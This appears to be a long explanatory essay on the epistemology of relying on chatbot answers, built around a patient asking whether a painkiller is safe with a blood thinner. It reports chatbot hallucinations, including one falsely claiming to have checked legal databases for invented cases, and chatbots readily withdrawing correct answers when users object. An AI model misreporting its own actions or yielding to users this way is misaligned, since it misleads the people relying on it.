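# When people should rely on generative AI to make decisions

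## What does it mean to rely on a generative system's output?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or other content in response to requests. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that have learned the statistical patterns of language from very large collections of text. People use chatbots to draft letters and translate menus. They also use them to get information that they then act on, for example by taking a medicine, signing a lease, or staying at home instead of seeing a doctor. Whether this is reasonable depends on what kind of evidence a chatbot's answer is, how well the user can tell good answers from bad ones, and what is at stake. The subject therefore draws on the philosophy of knowledge and trust as well as decision theory, psychology and law.

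A woman who takes a blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting, wakes with back pain and asks a chatbot whether the common painkiller in her cupboard is safe for her. The right answer depends on which painkiller it is. Ibuprofen and other anti-inflammatory painkillers can damage the stomach lining and impair clotting, so taking them with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) at ordinary doses is usually safer. She knows none of this. Within seconds, the chatbot gives her a clear, courteous answer. She can act on it, ask a pharmacist, or ignore it and decide on her own.

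### How a system produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

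where t₁, t₂ and so on are the successive tokens. Because the software usually draws at random from these probabilities, the same question can bring differently worded answers, and now and then contrary ones. The probabilities also measure how well a string of words continues the text. They do not measure how likely a claim about painkillers is to be true, although the two often go together, since much of what people have written about painkillers is accurate.

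The probabilities come from training. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe the basic phase in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights according to the difference between the prediction and the token that follows. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results. This further training affects how the model's answers sound as well as how accurate they are, and one can improve without the other.

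The same philosophers give examples of what can go wrong. In March 2023, one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* and got a date in the nineteenth century. In July, the same question produced the answer 1502. They suspect that user feedback had corrected the model, but two queries cannot settle that, because an unchanged model might also have given a different answer the second time. A request for an essay with references produced a citation to a nonexistent 2018 article by "B. Hutchinson", in a field where Edwin Hutchins is a founding figure. A false or invented statement that a system presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these examples, but the invented reference illustrates the mechanism well because it was a highly plausible continuation.

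Many current systems add web search and other tools. The software fetches pages or database entries and adds them to the text that the model continues, often with links the user can follow. It may also hand arithmetic to a separate program. The model still writes the reply token by token, so it can summarize an accurate page incorrectly.

### Prose in place of a score

Earlier decision aids mostly returned a score or a label. A drug-interaction checker, for example, takes the names of two medicines and returns a grade such as "major" or "minor". With so few possible outputs, researchers can count how often each one is right, and regular users learn what each one means. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with another medicine, the reply may contain a general rule, an exception for older patients, a maximum dose and advice on when to see a doctor. Some of these may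 be right and others wrong, and researchers can't count how often this exact reply has been right before. The reply also depends on how she words her question. If she doesn't mention her old stomach ulcer, the chatbot may not mention it either, whereas a form might have had a box for it. But she gets an answer in terms she understands, and she can ask follow-up questions.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies a danger in the finished look of generated prose. When an answer shows no signs of uncertainty, conflict or evidence, the user gets it without having done the work of judging. The paper calls this condition "Epistemia" and attributes it to the architecture of the models, which lack internal means of checking their output. But a classifier's bare label hides its grounds just as thoroughly, so the finished form cannot be the only difference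 between the two. Prose also makes it look as if someone has thought the matter through.

What it means to rely on a model's output also depends a good deal on the system around the model. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares a clinician who consults a general-purpose model by itself with one who uses the same model inside a system with more safeguards. That system retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. No claim goes into the patient's notes until the clinician has checked it and signed it off. The paper offers this comparison as an illustration, without measurements. It is still a reason not to judge reliance by the model alone, because the clinician can check much more in the second case even if the model generates text in the same way.

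### Epistemic technology or cognitive artefact

Philosophers have tried to place these systems among more familiar tools. Alvarado (2022), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, described AI as "exclusively and intrinsically designed" to enhance people's capacities as knowers ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The later journal version of *AI as an Epistemic Technology* is more guarded and speaks of what AI is primarily for. Its case has three parts:

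- *Contexts*: people design and deploy AI for use in inquiry and similar settings.
- *Content*: AI manipulates material such as data.
- *Operations*: it does so through operations such as prediction and analysis.

Alvarado wants a narrow category, because if everything that helps inquiry counted, the laboratory coffee maker would have a central role in science. He also holds that use alone doesn't determine what belongs in the category, since one could build an abacus out of hammers, but a hammer as it stands cannot do an abacus's job.

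A calculator meets the test only in part. Its content fits because it handles numbers, and its context often fits because people use it in laboratories as well as at shop tills. Its operations are a doubtful fit, because Alvarado separates the low-level operations of a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, from the higher-level ones of machine learning, and long division seems closer to the compiler's. A library plainly has the right context and content, but it stores and retrieves, and the reader does the analysis. It would pass only if finding the right book counted as an epistemic operation. Both results are compatible with Alvarado's view that other epistemic technologies can exist and that AI has a special position among them.

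Chatbots are a harder case for this view because their makers also offer them for writing stories and passing the time, which are not inquiry. "Prediction" also means something different for a chatbot, whose language model predicts the next token, than for a medical classifier, which predicts whether a scan shows a tumour. The language model's predictions about words give us information about painkillers, for example, only if training has tied those words closely enough to the facts about painkillers, and we can find out whether it has only by testing.

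Watkins's *This Isn't a Calculator* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who groups language models with writing, print, libraries and search engines as "cultural technologies". The description is fair in that the models' content comes from other people's writing. But unlike a library book, which names its author, a chatbot's paragraph can blend many sources without naming any of them.

The calculator comparison has been more popular, and *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, shows where it fails. A calculator returns the same result each time for the same input, and it leaves more of the work to its user than a language model does. Someone who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator still decides which numbers to add and why to divide, and then interprets the result. The calculator only does the arithmetic. A language model can do all of these steps, including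 framing the problem and interpreting the result. In the painkiller case, the model's answer already includes a choice about which of the woman's circumstances matter and what the pharmacology means for her.

Heersmink and colleagues start from a broader category, the *cognitive artefact*, which is an object or structure that contributes to a cognitive task such as remembering, calculating or looking for information. Language models, navigation systems and online encyclopedias all belong to it. Language models stand out because they do much of the task from a short request, and because a single program performs many different tasks. Heersmink and colleagues separate the cognitive functions of these models, such as summarising or translating, from their epistemic function of supplying information, though they admit that the two overlap. The distinction is still useful to the woman with the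 bad back, because she can check a summary of the drug's leaflet against the leaflet she pasted in, but has nothing to check the reply against if she only asks whether the drug is safe.

The two labels have different consequences for a user. If a chatbot is an epistemic technology, she should judge it by the quality of its information, not by its patience or good manners. The label doesn't guarantee that the information is good, because Alvarado applies "epistemic" to things that fail at their purpose as well as to things that achieve it. If a chatbot is a cognitive artefact, she should first settle which task it is performing, because a good translation is poor evidence that its advice on drugs is good.

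A practised carpenter stops noticing the hammer and attends to the nail, and software designers aim for the same effect. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this is a liability when the tool is a source of claims. When users stop noticing the tool, and it also has a chatbot's human-like manner, they are encouraged to trust answers that may not deserve it. They stop to reflect only when an answer looks plainly wrong, which requires already knowing the subject. The argument rests largely on philosophical analysis and on the researchers' own sessions with two chatbots in 2023, so experiments are needed to test how far it holds for users in general.

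### Believing, accepting, relying and trusting

People who say that they "trust the chatbot" may mean any of several things, and one can be true without the others. *Believing* an output means thinking it is true, while *accepting* it for a purpose means using it as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. The woman may doubt a warning about her painkiller and still skip the painkiller tonight, because a sore back is bearable. She cannot simply decide to believe the warning, but she can decide to act on it tonight without committing herself to do the same next week.

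*Reliance* means using an output as a ground for belief or action. Someone who leaves a packet of medicine unopened because of a chatbot's warning relies on that warning, even if she only half believes it. If she had already read the same warning in the leaflet, she might fully believe the chatbot's output without relying on it. Philosophers do not always distinguish belief from reliance. For example, a note in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* uses "accepting" to cover believing a result, justifying reliance on it and treating it as admissible.

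*Trust*, as most philosophers use the word, is reliance plus an attitude to the source. A patient may feel betrayed by a pharmacist who doesn't check her prescription, but a faulty thermometer can only disappoint her. *Caveat usor* (2023) describes the resulting dispute over AI. "Trust enthusiasts" hold that people can and should trust AI once developers have made it trustworthy. Many philosophers reply that trust is a relation between persons, so trusting a machine is a kind of category mistake. *Keep Trusting* points out that people barely distinguish "trust" from "rely on" in ordinary speech. They say that they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist, which makes it hard to test intuitions about trust in AI.

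Alvarado takes a position between the camps, arguing in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2022) that only *epistemic trust* can be appropriate for AI. This is trust in a source strictly for its capacity to provide information. A patient's trust in a doctor as someone who cares for her is a poor model for it, and so is trust in a medicine. He leaves open whether AI has earned even epistemic trust. Ryan, whose view Alvarado discusses in a note, would call confidence that assumes nothing about the source's motives mere reliance. The distinction matters little for the woman with the painkiller, who needs to know on either view whether the chatbot gives correct answers about drug interactions.

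Trusting a system's maker is different from trusting the system, because a company consists of people who can make and break promises. A user may trust the company to have tested its product honestly and still have little reason to rely on a particular answer. Symons and Alvarado, cited by Alvarado, argue more generally that good reason to trust a method or a person does not automatically carry over to a new technology derived from it. A user who distrusts the company may still have good reason to rely on an answer if she can follow its link to the official drug leaflet and check it. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* makes this kind of checking a condition of warranted trust. If a model's output describes a drug as contraindicated, meaning that patients with a given condition should not take it, a reader should be able to trace the claim to a specific guideline or study.

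### Relying too much and too little

One simple way to score reliance is by results alone. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct ones. If the woman takes ibuprofen because the chatbot's reply wrongly described it as safe for her, she overrelies. If she takes it despite a correct warning from the chatbot, she underrelies.

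The same person can overrely and underrely on a source, even in one afternoon, so a general call for more or less trust does not help much. Suppose a source answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. Someone who accepts every answer overrelies on the ten wrong ones, and someone who rejects every answer underrelies on the 90 correct ones. These counts also treat all errors alike, although a bleeding stomach is much worse than a needless day of backache.

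Scoring by results also ignores a person's reasons. If the woman accepts a correct answer because its tone was friendly, she gets a perfect score despite using a bad method, which will fail her when the next friendly answer is wrong. An output's *warrant* is what justifies relying on it, which is separate from whether the output happens to be right. The definitions also don't cover her call to the pharmacist, because while she waits for someone to pick up, she has neither accepted nor rejected the answer.

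## Is an output testimony, an instrument reading or something else?

A patient who asks a pharmacist about a painkiller can judge the answer partly by whether he knows about drug interactions and has any reason to mislead her. When she takes her temperature, she only needs to know whether the thermometer is accurate, which she can judge by how well its readings have matched known temperatures. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes this contrast from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, who distinguish an *informant*, such as the pharmacist, from a mere *source* of information, such as the thermometer. We can challenge informants, accept their corrections and ask whether they are sincere.

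If the woman with the blood thinner treats the chatbot as a witness, she will look for signs of honesty and expertise, but a language model can reproduce those signs from its training text even when its answer is wrong. To treat it as an instrument, she needs test results showing how often it answers questions like hers correctly, which she probably doesn't have.

### What testimony usually requires

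Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which someone tells someone else something, in court or at a bus stop. Most of them reserve the word for persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this restriction:

- *Intentions*: a person who testifies means to convey information.
- *Normative assessment*: she is responsible for what she tells us, so we can criticise her for being careless or irrational.
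- *Trust*: people can trust her and not merely rely on her.

On the usual view, a chatbot fails on all three counts. Sanford Goldberg, one of the philosophers Freiman discusses, says that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine produced the announcement may have as good a basis for believing it as before. So an output that isn't testimony can still be a good reason to believe something.

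Freiman argues that the standard view is anthropocentric because it builds human features into the definition of testimony. He thinks it therefore explains little about the many beliefs that people now get from machines that talk. He points out that philosophers have already relaxed the requirement for intentions in some human cases. For example, they count private diaries as testimony, although the diarist may never have meant anyone to read them. This example gives his argument only limited support, because a diarist still believed something and meant something by her sentences.

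He proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for outputs that state or imply a proposition, that an AI generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that people experience much as they would experience being told something by a person. He does not claim that chatbots have intentions or can bear responsibility, and he thinks questions about both should go to the people and institutions behind the technology. On his definition, someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if an output meets the conditions for AI-testimony and the proposition is true. That seems too generous. A program that picked "safe" or "unsafe" at random and put the result in a friendly sentence would meet the conditions whenever it happened to be right, but the woman still wouldn't know whether her painkiller was safe. The definition identifies a kind of communication, but to explain knowledge it needs a further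 condition about how the output came to be correct.

### Quasi-testimony and other proposals

In earlier work, Freiman and Boaz Miller called a machine's linguistic output "quasi-testimony" if people designed the machine to produce it in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony, and if the output conforms to a norm that resembles, or is parasitic on, the norms for human speakers. An example is a loudspeaker announcement that a flight is boarding. A traveller who heads for the gate thinks the announcement *ought* to be right, and isn't just predicting from past flights that it will be. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) quotes this definition and criticises it.

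Freiman and Miller also list ways in which quasi-testimony differs from testimony. They say that machines are not playful, that their assertions stay within a prescribed context, that they make errors because they are sensitive to input, and that only human testimony has moral value in its own right. The points about play and context are outdated, since chatbots now write jokes and answer questions on almost any subject. Testimony doesn't require playfulness either, since people with no sense of humour can testify. Álvarez and Espinosa regard the moral difference as the important one.

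Álvarez and Espinosa's objection to the concept starts from Paul Faulkner's distinction between two kinds of trust. *Predictive* trust is depending on someone to do something and expecting that they will. *Affective* trust adds the expectation that depending on them will itself move them to do it. Affective trust makes sense among people partly because a speaker who deceives others loses credibility and the benefits that come with it. Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* requires that an entity capable of assertion produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it. As Álvarez and Espinosa report the view, sanction requires that hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A language model could meet the first two conditions, but nothing is bad for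 a chatbot, though its errors may be bad for the company that sells it. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that its resemblance to a testifier is superficial. They add that we can nearly always trace an airport announcement to someone responsible for it, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a language model will generate.

A chatbot faces no sanctions for being wrong, which is a good reason not to call its output "testimony" but a weaker reason to ignore it. The threat of sanctions can make a source accurate, but so can testing and correcting it, as with a thermometer. The woman can reasonably rely on a pharmacist she has never met because he could lose his licence. Since a chatbot faces no such threat, she needs more direct evidence that its answers to questions like hers are accurate.

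In his master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new or revised concepts help much with the questions people want answered, such as when to rely on an AI "expert". He proposes to keep the ordinary concept of testimony and model chatbots *as if* they were human testifiers, as scientists do when they reason from analogies. For example, we could ask how far existing theories about how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree apply to chatbots that disagree. The method depends on listing the differences as carefully as the similarities. One difference is that two chatbots that agree may have learned from much the same text, whereas two pharmacists who agree have usually trained separately.

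Other proposals treat an output as a report of someone else's words, or as a kind of fiction. In a conference abstract in a UC Irvine booklet (2026), Ted Mark suggests that a language model can generate indirect reports of what some speaker would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing such a report only if, among other conditions, the speaker is an authority on the subject, the authority asserts the claim in some utterance, and the model reliably reports the content of that utterance. This explains what is wrong with an invented reference, since no authority ever said the thing reported. But a user who sees only the report can't tell whether anyone said it.

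Fintan Mallory holds that when we talk with a chatbot, we play a game of make-believe in which it is a speaker. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a related view of Ruyant's, on which chatbot outputs are props in such a game, at least to the extent that the system isn't trained by direct inputs from the world. Make-believe may explain how people can converse with a program that means nothing by its words. But an output about ibuprofen can fit the game and still be false, so the make-believe account doesn't help people decide whether to take the drug.

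*Grounding Without Corrective Control* holds that a text-trained model inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of a testifier. This inheritance supports an answer only if people's corrections to their claims survive text selection and training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than who said something, where it came from, or what later counted against it. If that is right, a chatbot should be better at giving the usual advice on blood thinners than at naming the guideline that contains it or noticing that a newer guideline has replaced it. Researchers could test this prediction, unlike most proposals about what to call the output.

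### Pritchard's argument about interpersonal trust

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, asks whether a chatbot could deserve the kind of trust we place in a person who tells us something. His argument has three steps:

1. An informant is worthy of this trust only if she presents what she believes to be true.
2. A generative system does not understand the information it produces, so it cannot believe it.
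3. A generative system is therefore not even a candidate for interpersonal trust.

Pritchard supports the belief condition with the case of a liar who gets the facts wrong and so tells the truth by accident. We would still feel betrayed on finding out. He regards the condition as minimal, since we normally expect more of people. A car salesman who sees that a customer is badly mistaken about a car, and lets her buy it, may not say anything false, but he betrays her if she trusted him. Pritchard bases the claim about understanding on how the systems work. Training on huge amounts of human writing makes them good at mimicking thought, which they can do without thinking. In this respect he considers a chatbot closer to a thermometer than to a liar, who at least could have told us what she believes. People who trust a chatbot as they would trust a person have fallen for the *ELIZA effect*, the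 tendency to read thought and understanding into human-like output, named after an early chatbot.

A case that Pritchard borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey tests the belief condition. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution well because it is her job, but she believes none of it and keeps this to herself. Pritchard says that her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches them, but that they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. Some would, especially those who had given up their own creationism under her influence. Others might say that she had agreed to teach the science and had done so. Pritchard allows that what a teacher has to assert professionally may not express her beliefs, although he raises this only when asking whether she is lying. The same point makes the belief condition harder to defend for anyone who speaks as part of a job or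 other role.

For someone who has to decide what to do, the more important part of the case is that the pupils are right to rely on the teacher even though she doesn't believe what she teaches. Lackey used the example to argue a related point, that hearers can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says. But the teacher's lessons are accurate because she knows what biologists have found and chooses to pass it on. A chatbot also lacks belief in what it says. Whether its answers on drug interactions follow what pharmacologists have found depends on its training and on any documents it retrieves, and we have to test whether they do.

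The claim that generative systems believe nothing is also open to dispute. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent about whether they understand their outputs. Bell assumes for now that current systems lack mental states, but he notes that functionalist theories could allow machines to have them, because those theories identify mental states by the role they play. He also cites the philosophers Cappelen and Dever as optimistic about current systems.

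Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, only on written records of Othello games. It became good, though not perfect, at suggesting legal moves, and the researchers found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. This is evidence that a model trained only to predict text can come to represent what the text is about. But Othello is a simple game with fixed rules, and representing the board falls short of belief on most accounts.

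If the dissenters are right that chatbots have beliefs, chatbots would be candidates for interpersonal trust, but they would still have to deserve it, and the answer about ibuprofen would be no more accurate. Even if Pritchard is right, the woman can still ask whether to rely on the answer. Pritchard himself gives the example of a client who can rely on a careless tax adviser because the adviser's boss audits his work. His case against relying on chatbots is a separate argument about how easily their answers could have been false.

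### Are the outputs "bullshit"?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech made without concern for whether it is true, which differs from lying because liars care about the truth and want to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that a chatbot that produces a false claim is bullshitting, rather than lying or hallucinating, because the program cannot care about truth and its designers made it to produce text that looks as if it could be true. They distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims. They hold that chatbot outputs are at least soft bullshit, and more tentatively suggest that they may be hard bullshit.

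Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt held that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". So soft bullshit leaves out the attempt to deceive, which Frankfurt considered essential, and hard bullshit requires something like an intention, which many of the same critics deny that chatbots have.

Pritchard finds a similar indifference in how chatbots respond to correction. When a user points out a falsehood, the chatbot usually withdraws it at once. A deceiver would have reason to defend it, and someone who was honestly confused would not give it up so readily. But this is weak evidence, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may also withdraw a correct answer.

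*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies to Hicks and colleagues that they misapply Frankfurt's concept to a system that isn't an agent. This seems right insofar as indifference is a fault only in something that could have cared. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers tied them to the temperature. A chatbot's outputs should likewise be judged by how closely its makers have tied them to the facts. That may vary with the kind of training. According to *AI assertion*, models with only basic training on text do not produce outputs with a descriptive function. Developers who then reward a model for correct answers connect its outputs to the truth in a way that basic training did not aim to, although nothing in the model cares about being right.

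Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to blanket moral judgements and asks for memorable concepts that target specific kinds of problematic output or use. The woman's case supports him. If every output is bullshit, then so is the correct warning about ibuprofen, and the label doesn't help her tell it from a wrong one. The label may still have some value as a reminder that the system can sound confident even when it is wrong.

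Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts the label "bullshit" and asks what people can learn from AI anyway. Suppose a gallery visitor who wants to sound clever says that the village in one of Monet's *Haystacks* shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and sees that it does. She has learned something, and she still knows it after he admits he was making it up. If he made up how many hours he slept last night, she would learn nothing, because she couldn't check. Landes calls the things we could find out for ourselves, with enough time and effort, our *epistemic reach*, and he advises people to stay within it when they use chatbots to learn. Computer code qualifies because the user can run it, and a moral argument because she can think it through. Drug interactions are a harder case because she can't run a clinical trial herself. Reading the leaflet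 is a good check, but it means relying on other people's word again.

### Why familiar tests of a source fail

Someone who stops treating a chatbot's output as testimony might look for a test record instead. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus doubts that a single figure for a chatbot's reliability, meaning the share of its answers that are correct, would make sense. The figure would vary with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers can change the system between one conversation and the next. This is a strong objection to a single figure for all chatbots, but a weaker one to a figure for a named version on a defined kind of question, such as interactions between common drugs. Researchers can produce figures like that, but they go out of date quickly.

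Magnus then describes five common ways people decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that all of them work at least somewhat less well for chatbot output.

People often rely on a source's authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority, because it has a model of discourse and no independent connection to the world the discourse is about. His example is a pair of lawyers who were fined in 2023 after submitting court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, the reply was that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Magnus considers the Othello experiment as an objection and replies that a chatbot's training also covers the history of the game, Shakespeare's play and much else, all of which may influence a suggested move. This explains why a chatbot might play Othello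 worse than a specialised program, but it doesn't show that a chatbot never represents the board.

Style is a useful clue to a human writer's expertise, because people who write like physicists have usually learned some physics. Training a model on experts' prose breaks this link, because the model can write like an expert even when it gets the substance wrong.

*Plausible content* can help people reject a chatbot's claim, but it gives them little reason to accept one. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", it replied that the name honours William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who reads the name can dismiss that answer. But when a person makes a plausible claim, we accept it partly because she has asserted it and not merely guessed. Magnus argues that a chatbot does not distinguish between asserting and guessing, so a plausible sentence may be a guess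 worded as a fact.

People also test a source on topics they know and, if it does well, trust it on others. Magnus calls this *calibration*, though the word more often means a match between stated confidence and accuracy. This makes sense if a source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT could give a pretty good account of inductive risk, which is widely discussed in the philosophy of science, but a flatly wrong one of the closely related but obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. A reader who knew the first topic would have had a misleading reason to trust ChatGPT on the second.

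The last method is *sampling*, or believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. If the woman also consults a pharmacist and a drug leaflet, he would ask why she needs the chatbot at all. One answer is that it may tell her what to look up.

Magnus's James–Rudner–Douglas examples come from a version of ChatGPT available from late 2022 through 2023. When a newer system links to a web page, a reader can judge the page's authority instead of the chatbot's, but only if she opens the link. Magnus concludes that many of our usual methods do not readily apply to chatbots. He does not claim to have proved that chatbots can't be trusted.

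### The seven fault lines

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* divides human judgement into seven stages and argues that language models differ from people at each. The table's first three columns summarise this account, and the last applies it to the painkiller.

| Fault line | People | Language models | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text | No sign of a bruise or an ulcer that the user leaves out |
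| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens | A negation lost, so that a warning reads as permission |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of things and people | Use statistical associations between words | Little, if the associations fit the pharmacology |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | None directly |
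| Causality | Reason about causes and what would happen otherwise | Depend on correlations in text | Errors about unusual combinations of drugs |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output | A confident reply where none is justified |
| Value | Judge in the light of what matters to them, and face real stakes | Predict likely words | A poor weighing of risk against a night of pain |

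Some of these descriptions are contestable. The Othello experiment, for example, is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have only surface associations. But even if all seven are correct, they don't show that an answer is unusable. A thermometer falls short of human judgement on all seven, and we use it because it does one narrow job and we can test how well.

Differences in motivation and experience mainly concern how an answer came about. The woman has reason not to expect sympathy from a model, or a memory of last year's patients, but the dose it gives may still be right. The value fault matters more if she asks what she should do than if she asks which drugs interact, because only she can say how much a bad night matters to her. Differences in grounding and causality can make the answer factually wrong. A pharmacist might notice the bruises on her arm and ask about them, while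 a model has only what she types or uploads. For the causality fault, the paper cites experiments in which models did substantially worse on unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. Later models may do better, but it is sensible to be careful when asking about a rare mixture of medicines.

The paper also argues that "Epistemia", having an answer without doing the work of judging it, persists even when a system's answers are accurate. This is a weak objection to an accurate answer, though it may be a fair complaint about the effect on users' habits of judgement. Sailors who read a tide table also skip the work of evaluation, and rightly, because somebody competent has done it for them.

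The metacognitive fault is the most relevant to deciding whether to act. If a system can't detect that it lacks the facts, the woman gets the same smooth paragraph whether the answer is well established or invented. According to the paper, a model's "I'm not sure" is only a linguistic construction with no internal confidence behind it. Whether or not that is true, she needs those words to appear more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right, which researchers can check by counting.

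## Can a person come to know something by trusting a generative system?

Suppose researchers find that the chatbot is right about common drug interactions 99 times in 100. The woman taking a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, gets a correct warning and believes it. Some philosophers would say she now knows ibuprofen is risky for her, because her belief is true and comes from a source that is nearly always right. Others would say she was lucky, because the same source could easily have given her a false answer.

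### Justified belief from an opaque process

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but one good cup from an unreliable machine is no reason to expect another. The believer doesn't have to understand the process or prove that it is reliable. A child who sees a dog in the road is justified in believing it is there, even if the child doesn't know how vision works.

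Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations. Their problem was *epistemic opacity*, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right, and many simulations are opaque to everyone because no human being could check every step. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results. They call their view *computational reliabilism*:

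If S's belief that p results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief that p is justified.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation*: programmers verify that the code solves the intended equations, and they validate its results against measurements.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers build several different models and see whether the same result appears in all of them. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing.
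- *A history of successes and failures*: programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists choose the assumptions and notice results outside the expected range.

A chatbot may be reliable, but its reliability is harder to establish than a computer simulation's. Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and it is of little use here because nobody has written down equations for a good answer about painkillers. Researchers can validate a chatbot's answers against an approved drug reference, but both their results and a history of success count for less once the developer has replaced the model that produced them. Agreement between chatbots trained on the same text is also weaker evidence than agreement between independently designed simulations.

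On Goldman's view, the woman doesn't need to establish that the chatbot is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this for her belief, but they hold that anyone who claims a method is reliable must give reasons for the claim, and that those reasons must themselves come from reliable methods. So the woman may be justified in believing the warning, but a clinic that tells its patients to consult the chatbot would have to produce test results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

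In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and warns against treating a high accuracy score as proof of reliability. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would pick out the "criminal" about 95% of the time. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network didn't consider, and he doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set of faces. For him, reliability is a propensity to be right over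 an appropriate range of cases, and a good record on one set of cases is only evidence of it.

Durán adds that a system may be reliable only *locally*. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement, although it had been more successful in the United States. A chatbot could likewise be reliable on ibuprofen but not on a rare combination of heart drugs.

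*Internalists* about justification find all this too permissive, since they think a person needs access to the grounds of her belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reliable belief alone cannot explain how human knowledge has accumulated, because that happened through people reflecting on their grounds and improving them. This is a good reason for pharmacologists to examine their grounds, but a weaker reason to require the same of every patient, since knowledge can grow as long as some people reflect.

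### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard grants that generative systems are generally reliable, in the sense that their answers are very probably accurate. He argues that this isn't enough:

1. Relying on something for an outcome is appropriate only if the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
2. Knowledge requires safety too. A person knows something only if her belief, given how she formed it, could not easily have been false.
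3. The answers of generative systems are mostly right, but they could easily be false.
4. So someone who believes an answer only because a generative system gave it does not know that it is true.

A thrill-seeker hanging from a penthouse balcony may well survive, but he is not safe, because he would die if he lost his grip. He would be safe on the sofa inside. Pritchard then imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Nor should anyone trust a car that barely starts each morning, even if it has always started so far. He says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that they could not easily be left without a working one, not because the main parachute has a low success rate.

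Pritchard's example for knowledge is a national lottery. A ticket holder who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that her ticket is a loser. But Pritchard says she doesn't know this, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for her to be wrong. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. For anyone unconvinced, he suggests imagining a friend tearing up your ticket because the odds against it are so long. You would protest that the friend didn't know it was a loser.

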